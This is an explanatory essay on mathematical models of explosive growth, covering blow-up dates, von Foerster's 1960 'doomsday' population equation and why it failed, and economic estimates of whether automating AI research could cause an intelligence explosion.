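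The gap between exponential growth and a blow-up is narrow for rules of this form. Multiplying X log X by log(log X) gives still faster growth with no blow-up date, but squaring the logarithm, as in X(log X)^2, produces one. Ord suggests that X log X could arise if X is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of how many others there are, because researchers learn a little from one another. Multiplying the number of researchers by the contribution of each gives X log X. He later found that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, had made the same argument in 2003. Kurzweil thought a rule with a blow-up date was hard to justify, since he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

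A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence that growth will reach infinity at a finite date. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure never becomes infinite. On a hyperbola, by contrast, the growth rate doubles when half the remaining time has passed, so if it doubles in a month, the curve would reach infinity one month later. Three good data points could distinguish these two paths, but they could not show what happens afterwards, because the integral covers all levels of X, including those nobody has yet observed, and the growth rule may change as X rises.

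### The time round the loop

In all these equations, each gain immediately starts to produce further gains, but real feedback takes time. Ord points out that when a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Nobody hears the separate steps, but in AI research one round of feedback may take months or years, because someone has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

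Growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date if the generation time is fixed, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each round adds X² to X, starting from 1. The smooth version, dX/dt = X², reaches infinity at time 1. The stepwise version, with one round per unit of time, gives 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the first five rounds, which is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date. The same reasoning holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum.

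For X to reach infinity at a finite date, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, so the generation times must have a finite sum. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so no blow-up occurs. Ord calls the requirement of a finite sum the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. X must also grow beyond every bound as the rounds go on. Both conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient.

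Whether X reaches infinity at a finite date depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter, and hardly at all on how much each one achieves. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, each round multiplies X by 2^X, but the nth round takes time 1/n, and X never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to X but takes time 1/n^1.01, and X does reach infinity at a finite date. If the first round in the second case lasted a month, infinitely many rounds would be over in a little more than 100 months.

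This also means that doubling times, which most discussions of fast growth rely on, can mislead. In the sequence 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays constant. Anyone who tracked only the doubling time would expect the sequence to reach infinity at a finite date, which cannot happen if the generation time is constant.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model. They keep time continuous, but make research effort at each moment depend on software quality a fixed time earlier. Over any period no longer than this delay, effort depends only on earlier quality levels, which are finite, so growth over that period must be finite too. The same argument applies to each later period. With a three-month delay and their illustrative settings, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is X log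 X growth. They add that their proof does not cover a system with a second feedback channel that acts instantly.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to fall all the way to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI agent rewriting the software scaffold around itself in seconds, but he expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI might shorten each of these times a great deal and still reach some minimum. Ord's view is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem, but it seems the safer assumption, since the alternative requires every essential step, including the physical ones, to become arbitrarily fast.

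If rounds have a minimum length and each one improves X by a constant proportion, Ord expects growth to go through four phases, of which only the second is super-exponential. Growth is first exponential, at the pace of human research. The growth rate then climbs while automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, the growth rate falls as X nears some ceiling.

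The smooth equation can still be useful for most of the time before t*. A stepwise process lags somewhat behind the smooth curve, but departs from it completely only when X would have to double within a single round to follow the curve. In the worked example, with one-year rounds, that happens about three and a half years before t*, when the curve has reached nearly 400 times its starting level.

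### Two types of growth explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones call these two cases Type I and Type II growth explosions. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord's X log X is Type I, and the growth equation with ε above 0 is Type II.

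Their chapter gives a simple example of each type. In the first, machines do all the work of making goods, so output is proportional to the stock of machines, while technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model. The growth rate of output then rises exponentially, in step with technology, and has no upper limit, but it is finite at every date, so the explosion is Type I. In the second, machines also do all the research. Improvements in technology then contribute to further improvements, the growth equation applies to technology, and the explosion is Type II if ε is positive.

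Aghion and colleagues note that people who name a year for the singularity differ on whether that year marks the start of a Type I regime or the moment of a Type II infinity. They read Kurzweil's date, around 2045, as the start of a Type I regime and Vinge's essay as describing a Type II infinity, although Vinge's wording fits either.

The types classify growth curves by shape, which is a poor guide to speed. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek list both types among the possible effects, along with a fall in the growth rate and a single permanent rise in it. A world economy that moved to 30 percent growth and stayed there would fit the weak version of the explosive-growth claim, but it would count as a permanent rise rather than an explosion of either type. An economy whose growth rate began at 3 percent and itself rose by 1 percent a year, to 3.03 percent after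 the first year, would count as a Type I explosion, although after a century it would be growing at only about 8 percent.

### What the infinity means

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg found only one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, in whose theory a collapsing universe processes infinite information before it ends.

Everyone else must assume that something the equation leaves out takes over before t*. If X has a ceiling, the curve flattens. If X can gain only so much per year, the curve becomes a straight line, and if its percentage growth rate has a maximum, the curve becomes an exponential. Physical ceilings can be very high. Sandberg cites a physical bound that would let an object of one kilogram and one metre store about 10^43 bits. He also notes that the volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than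 light, so growth that depends on matter and energy must eventually slow down.

A hyperbola can fit well for a long time before any such ceiling shows. Suppose the worked example has a ceiling at a million times the starting level, and the growth rate falls short of the equation's by the fraction of the ceiling that output has reached. In year 66, after thirteen doublings, output is at 1 percent of the ceiling, and growth is 1 percent slower than the equation implies. A hyperbola fitted to all 66 years would match this ten-thousandfold increase with almost no sign of trouble. Its forecast for the following year would be badly wrong, because about ten months later output has nearly reached the ceiling and growth is almost over.

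It would also be hard to infer the ceiling from those 66 years of data, because the record would look practically the same with a ceiling ten times higher. So a good fit supports the equation over the range the data cover, but the height at which growth stops has to come from another source, such as physics or engineering.

A measure can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a machine makes an error in 10 percent of its tasks, and engineers reduce that rate by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per error starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and is infinite after ten, when the machine has stopped making mistakes. This growth is an exact hyperbola with ε = 1. Ord compares such cases to the event horizon of a black hole. The equations in the first mathematical description, from 1916, had a singularity there, and physicists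 took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. He warns that the "time horizon" published by the AI evaluator METR, which rates a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, is a measure of this kind. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on the kind of task tested, but the system might still lack other abilities.

Other changes of scale don't affect a blow-up. If X goes to infinity at t*, so does its logarithm. But whether growth is super-exponential does depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

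### The economists' objection

Many economists have discarded the equation because it produces an infinity. Sandberg observed in 2010 that researchers mostly seemed to keep explosive growth out of published growth models by choosing equations that rule it out.

Solow's 1994 article is an important source of this attitude. He was criticising models in which growth could continue for ever only if returns to capital were exactly constant, which in the notation here means ε = 0. He set ε at 0.05 instead. A 20 percent increase in capital then raises output by slightly more than 21 percent, and he thought the difference might be too small to detect. If the economy invests a tenth of its output and starts with capital worth one year's output, output reaches infinity in about 200 years. He wrote that such a calculation should "never be taken literally". He argued that one would "have to believe in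 the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns, and that a model whose long-run behaviour depends on an undetectable difference is too fragile to trust.

Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, call an equation for knowledge plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and, going back in time, shrinks to zero only in the infinitely distant past. In the simple growth equation, every positive ε violates the first condition, and every negative ε that they consider violates the second. For example, if ε = −0.5 and knowledge now grows at 3 percent a year, the equation implies that there was no knowledge until 67 years ago. Only exponential growth (ε = 0) meets both conditions. It too fails if a steadily growing population does the research, because the equation then implies that some knowledge existed before there were any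 people.

Sandberg quotes this rule but rejects it. He sees no good reason to require a highly simplified model of a complicated process to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which physicists treat as limits of the theories, and the theories remain useful elsewhere. He judges a growth model's plausibility mostly by how well it fits the past and present, away from the singularity. He adds that blow-ups appear whenever knowledge has increasing returns, so a rule against them excludes a range of possible economies before anyone has looked at the evidence.

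Sandberg's argument is more convincing, and the part of Hakenes and Irmen's own result that concerns the past supports it. Economists routinely use equations with a negative ε from some convenient date onward and ignore what the formula implies about earlier times. An equation that starts to apply at one date may also stop applying at a later one.

Solow's complaint about fragility is harder to dismiss, but it applies mainly to the distant future. With a starting growth rate of 3 percent and an ε of 0.05, the blow-up is 667 years away. After the first century, output would be about 26 times its starting level, compared with 20 times under steady growth. An error that size in ε would ruin a forecast for the year 2700 but hardly affect one for the next few decades. With a larger ε, both the blow-up and the serious forecast errors would come sooner.

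The taboo has weakened since Sandberg wrote, and economists now openly publish models that predict explosive growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* still lists infinite output among the objections to these models. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation in which full automation of software research, with 5 percent automation in other sectors, "generates a singularity within six years". Interpreted Sandberg's way, this means that growth under those assumptions would accelerate so sharply that within six years some limit missing from the model would have to constrain it.

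## What population and output have done over two thousand years

The most famous blow-up date is for the human population. In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, in which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. The paper predicted that the population would approach infinity on that day if growth continued as before. The day has now passed, so this is one of the few forecasts of a growth singularity that can be checked against the outcome.

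### The doomsday equation

Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they run short of food, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that people are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions, until the whole species resembles a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may be better at keeping its members alive. The researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N, which gives the growth equation from the previous section with N in place of X and 1/k in place of ε.

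They searched the literature, found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed merely to repeat another. The curve that fitted best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The estimates typically lay about 7 percent away from it. Since k is 0.99, ε is about 1.01. The growth rate is then almost exactly proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left.

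The blow-up date had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

The paper contains other jokes. Extended backwards, the curve reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The three also calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, because technology had always kept up with population, but would be "squeezed to death."

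The paper ends more soberly, by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to work through births. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The three thought this would be extraordinarily difficult but saw no need to wait for famine to do it. Little of this reached the headlines. Science News titled its report that month *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

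### What happened instead

The table compares the formula's value in the middle of three years with estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 11 percent too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | just over 6 billion | about 15 percent too high |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion | 16 times too high |

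The population estimate for 1975 is the midpoint of the United Nations figures for 1970 and 1980 in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The estimate for 2000 is from the economist Brad DeLong, who put the population at 6 billion when he wrote in 1998. The estimate for 2025 is the United Nations figure of 8.23 billion, as reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

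For the first three decades, the formula predicted too small a population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

By then, though, the formula's growth rate had been wrong for years. Population grew by about 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it passed 1.9 percent in the mid-1970s and reached 2.7 percent in 1990. The real population had earlier grown faster than the curve and risen above it, and the curve took some twenty years to overtake it. In 1990 the formula's total was off by only about 4 percent, so a comparison of totals alone could have suggested that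 the hyperbola still fit well.

The passing of 13 November proves little, because the error range extends more than five years beyond it. The population totals refute the forecast. Even if the date of infinite population is moved to the end of that range and the other constants are left unchanged, the formula gives about 27 billion people for 2025. Population growth in 2026 is about 0.83 percent and falling.

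Most of those who marked the date treated it as a curiosity. Improbable Research, which runs the Ig Nobel Prizes, suggested in *Doomsday* (2026) that the three might have shared the 2011 mathematics prize if their date had been earlier. That prize went to six people who had wrongly predicted the end of the world. The comparison is a little unfair, because the three had a curve that stayed close to the actual figures for thirty years, and none of the six did.

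*Science* published the economist Javier Birchenall's reflection *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recognising the modelling innovation in von Foerster's paper, and its successes and eventual failure as a prediction, but thinks he missed that it was tongue-in-cheek. Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, says von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to bring population under control, not a doomsday in 2026, and wanted people to act before the planet's finite resources forced the change.

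The paper supports most of this. It says that people could control their numbers and urges them to, but it does not predict that they will, and it says that trends at the time did not point that way. Cohen's comment in Newsweek that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children" is true of the equation, but the paper's last page does consider that possibility. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The paper had called for a cut of that size. Population still grows because people live longer and because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

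### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster guessed that growth speeds up because people form coalitions. In 1993 Michael Kremer, an economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a mechanism based on two assumptions.

The first is about ideas. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million will use it, so a larger population gets more inventions without putting more effort into each. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. If A is the level of technology and p is the population, A grows at the rate gp, where g measures how inventive each person is.

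The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so at a given level of technology extra people make everyone poorer. When income is above a certain level, population rises until income is back there, and when it is below, population falls. Better technology therefore ends up as more people and leaves them no richer. Kremer writes output as Ap^α, where α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is then Ap^(α−1), and for this to stay constant population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Put the two assumptions together and the growth rate of population is

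(g/(1−α)) × p

which is proportional to population itself. This is von Foerster's curve, with ε equal to 1.

Kremer tested it on population estimates going back to one million BC. He found a strong link between the size of the population and its later growth, which would not exist if technology advanced independently of population. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and a line through the origin fitted the data well, as the theory requires. Population growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, he got values of ε between about 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the method and the years included.

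Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate whatever the cause, so his other test is more interesting. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded land bridges, leaving several groups of people with similar technology and almost no contact with one another. The larger territories presumably held more people, so their technology should have advanced faster.

| Region | Area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
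|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | No boomerangs, no means of making fire, no handles on stone tools |

Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, comes last. Its people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

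These odds are suggestive, but the regions differed in more than size, including their climates and the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also predicted the order of the regions better than their population densities. To match the rise in the Old World's density from 10,000 BC to 1500, Kremer needed a value of g/(1−α) about six times the one he had estimated from his population data. Even with that value, the model produced only about a sixth of the estimated density in the Americas. He blamed rough data and strong assumptions, and found it surprising that so crude a model came as close as it did.

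### The link that broke

Kremer's theory explains why the pattern it describes would end. In the model, technology improves ever faster, but population can't adjust instantly because women can have only so many children. Technology eventually grows faster than population, and income per person starts to rise.

Once income passes a certain level, people have fewer children as they get richer. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists: higher wages make a parent's time more expensive, education spreads, women's time in particular becomes more valuable, and parents depend less on their children for support. Better technology still increases food production, but the extra food no longer increases the population, which breaks the feedback loop between technology and population. Kremer observed that population growth had fallen below its old trend since 1970 because of rising income,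 whereas war, plague or tyranny had caused the earlier dips.

Population could not have followed the hyperbola for much longer in any case. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than ten to twenty years would require radical changes in fertility. Von Foerster's formula has population doubling in ten years from about 2007, and in six months by the end of 2025, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Biology therefore guaranteed that growth would fall below the formula before 2026. Famine might have been the cause, but growth slowed as early as the 1970s because people chose to have smaller families.

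Only one part of the loop changed, and population may affect ideas as strongly as ever. Sandberg cites the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who sees the departure from the curve as a change of strategy, in which parents invest more in fewer children and each child later contributes more to technology.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Total output is a better measure than population for the last two centuries, because people have become richer as well as more numerous. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used DeLong's series of world output to ask whether its history was one accelerating curve. He proposed that the economy grows exponentially for a long time in one "mode", until a faster mode overtakes it.

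He fitted this idea in two ways. The simpler one adds several exponentials together. The other, which he preferred, lets an old mode and a new one either substitute for each other, which makes the transition sharp, or help each other, which makes it slow.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, preferred version | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
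| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

His explanation is that a new mode starts as a small sector growing at its own fast rate, and total growth hardly changes until that sector is large. He offered science as a possible example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

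The simple sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. A closer fit was to be expected, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three. The preferred version also fits current growth poorly. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11 percent a year, and the economy should be well on its way to that rate by now, but it is growing at about 3 percent.

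Hanson then asked what would happen if another transition like the earlier ones occurred. In the preferred version, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. The simple sum gave doubling times from about 18 days to four years. The estimated date of the change was 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 under the simple sum, depending on which past mode served as the guide, and 1976 or 1996 under the preferred version, both already past when he wrote. With two or three transitions to learn from, these figures rest on little more than anecdotes, and Hanson himself remarked that the estimate of a few weeks was oddly precise.

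In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, added random shocks to the smooth curve. Earlier models treated the effect of a plague or a lucky century as a gap between the data and the curve. In Roodman's model, each shock changes the level of output and therefore all later growth, so the model gives a range of possible paths instead of a single blow-up date. He described the work in a long comment on Ben Garfinkel's critique, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. For world output since 10,000 BC, he estimated the exponent ε at about 0.55. With that exponent, no shocks, and initial growth of 3 percent a year, output would blow up in about 61 years.

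With shocks, the possible paths of future output spread so widely that their average is infinite. Even a tiny share of paths reaching infinity is enough to cause this, and the equation has certainly stopped applying on those paths. Roodman took the result only as a reason to give extreme outcomes somewhat more weight than a conventional forecast would.

He also looked for evidence against his own model. When he fitted it to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. This is weak evidence on its own, but he concluded that jumps in growth might be real and might all be in the past. He said this settles nothing about a singularity. If each growth mode arrives sooner and has a shorter doubling time than the last, Hanson's next transition could be followed within days by another with a doubling time of seconds.

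### How much the ancient numbers can bear

All of this rests on estimates for centuries in which nobody counted the world's people. The sources are also less independent than they seem. Kremer took most of his figures from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. DeLong took his long-run population figures from Kremer, and Hanson took his output figures from DeLong. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supplement to a book on the long-term future, says that Angus Maddison, whose income series is the standard one, also drew heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500. For early periods DeLong inferred income from population growth, so his ancient output figures are derived from population figures.

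The estimates in Kremer's appendix differ on the population in the year 1, and the choice among them affects whether population growth appears to speed up or slow down over the next 1,500 years. McEvedy and Jones put the population at 170 million, while other scholars' figures for about that time run from 133 million to 300 million. With 170 million, growth rises from 0.037 percent a year over the preceding ten thousand years to 0.061 percent between the year 1 and 1500. With Colin Clark's figure of 256 million, it falls from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. Either way, growth after 1500 is far faster than anything before, so the long acceleration is real, but we can't establish from the data that it was steady.

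Kremer could partly answer the concern that errors in the data created his result. His theory says small populations grow slowly, but a population recorded as too small will seem to grow too fast afterwards, so random errors should hide his result. He got similar results from three other data sets, although one had only five points. Garfinkel replied that the regressions mostly confirm what everyone knew, that growth has risen. Roodman thought this too harsh, since Kremer had also checked whether the gaps between his data and the fitted curve looked random, as they should if the curve has the right shape.

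Garfinkel's critique also used evidence from outside the atlas, including counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to how many people lived in a place. These studies suggest that farming set off separate bursts of growth in different regions, which looks more like Hanson's picture than Kremer's. Garfinkel himself guessed that growth in each era may have followed no simple pattern, under a rough ceiling on its speed. He rejected an ε of exactly 1, and Roodman objected that any ε above 0 still leads to a blow-up. On the present evidence, I am not confident in any particular exponent for the years before 1500.

 

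### A forecast that could fail

Von Foerster's equation gave a population figure for every year, so anyone can check when it went wrong and by how much. He and his two coauthors never claimed that the future was unknowable. If they meant the extrapolation seriously, their mistake was being too definite about it.

Rocha's reading comes closest to the claim that the future is unpredictable. He thinks von Foerster's larger point was that extrapolation from past data fails in systems that regulate themselves. But this criticizes only one method, and von Foerster's paper identified the quantity that would have to change and roughly by how much. Demographers who forecast births and deaths separately do much better than the hyperbola. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion and then decline slightly. Its forecast for 2100 has fallen by 6 percent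 in a decade, a noticeable but manageable error.

The episode suggests watching growth rates when fitting a hyperbola to output or AI capability, because they showed the break in the trend about twenty years before the totals did. It also suggests asking what each link in the feedback loop depends on. Kremer's loop broke because ideas came from people and richer people had fewer children. AI Impacts adds that this limit might not hold if machine intelligence can substitute for human labour.

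## What growth models say about automating research and work

If computers could do research, Kremer's feedback loop could run through machines instead of births. Firms can build and copy machines much faster than parents can raise children. Economists study this possibility with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe human research.

### The idea production function

The equation relates new technology to research effort and to the technology already known:

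dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. Ord notes that economists call the first effect "stepping-on-toes" and the second "fishing-out".

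Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, only A changes, so for any positive β the growth rate falls as A rises, though technology keeps improving. If β is 1, technology improves by the same amount every year. If β is 2, it eventually rises with the square root of time, so repeating the gains of the first century takes three more centuries.

Steady growth therefore needs a growing research workforce. If L grows by n percent a year, the growth rate of A settles once A^β rises as fast as L^λ. Technology then grows by r × n percent a year, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio, so each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of technology.

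The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, treats fishing-out as a main reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that using AI researchers would not solve this, because the problems themselves are difficult, whoever works on them.

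He is right about that, but the chip figures are compatible with a high r. Over those 43 years chips doubled in capacity about every two years, or about 21 times. To keep up that pace while productivity fell eighteen-fold, the industry had to raise its research effort eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity, so r was still far above 1 even though ideas got much harder to find. Evidence of fishing-out shows that β is positive, but an explosion depends on how β compares with λ.

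### AI in the researchers' place

Suppose AI systems can do every part of AI research. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can run. If C is the amount of computing power, or compute, then L = CA. Doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce without a single new chip. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

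When C is fixed, this is the growth equation from the section on blow-up dates, with ε = λ − β. Li and colleagues also write ε as β(r − 1), which is positive only when r is above 1.

The reason is that research effort and efficiency now raise each other. At r = 1, each doubling of the workforce produces just enough progress to double it again in the same time, so growth is exponential. Small differences from 1 add up. If β is 1, then after ten doublings of efficiency, progress is four times as fast as at the start when r is 1.2, and a quarter as fast when r is 0.8.

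Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even full automation may not lead to an intelligence explosion if ideas get harder to find too quickly. I. J. Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

Progress could still jump when r is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs. They divide the amount of text OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount an AI agent produces on a task that would take a person a working day. They get between 2 million and 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. With r below 1, such a workforce would bring a burst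 of progress that gradually fades.

Ord notes that this model describes a "labour explosion", because the software gets cheaper to run but no more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the related objection that if numbers could always make up for ability, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore models capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, separately from efficiency, its output per unit of compute on those tasks.

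Chan and colleagues observe that if ability matters this much, a gain in capability is worth more than the simple model implies. But a gain in efficiency alone would be worth less, because it only adds more researchers of the same mediocre ability.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

Chan and colleagues take their central figures from a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI. For three subfields of AI, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of training efficiency with the number of different authors publishing in each. Training efficiency rises as it takes less compute to reach a given level of performance. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, report two more estimates, one from an Epoch AI survey of several domains and one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden that allows for other kinds of software progress. Cunningham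 and colleagues use data on leading AI companies instead.

| Estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, three subfields | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 3.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden, AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Epoch AI survey, several domains | – | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, leading companies | about 1 | – |

Most of the central values favour an explosion, but the evidence is weak. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, so only one is entirely above 1.

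Averaging across the subfields, Chan and colleagues get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 and ε 0.39. If efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. As in the earlier example, the blow-up date for these numbers is 19 months away. The forecast of a tenfold speed-up therefore relies on the equation holding for about nine-tenths of the time until the blow-up, by which point the equation must have failed.

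The value of λ is also odd. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2.6. The data constrain the ratio r better than either exponent alone, so a correction that sets λ to 1 should keep r at 1.39 rather than leave β at 1.01, which would put r just below 1 and remove the explosion. Keeping r fixed lowers β to 0.72 and ε to 0.28, and the blow-up then comes after about 26 months instead of 19.

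Chan and colleagues list several possible biases. AI companies' compute grew rapidly over the years the data cover, and some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help only with a lot of compute. A loop running on a fixed stock of chips would gain less from the same research, so the true r may be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r. Counting authors can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how narrowly one defines a field. Economists have also tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

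### Is the loop already strong enough?

Full automation has not happened yet, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present mix of people and AI could sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: how much a gain in efficiency adds to AI capability, how much a gain in capability adds to research effort, and r.

They put r at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms, the number of staff and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and puts the last number at about 6.5. The remaining number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

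Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated in a company survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of only 9 percent per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be strengthening.

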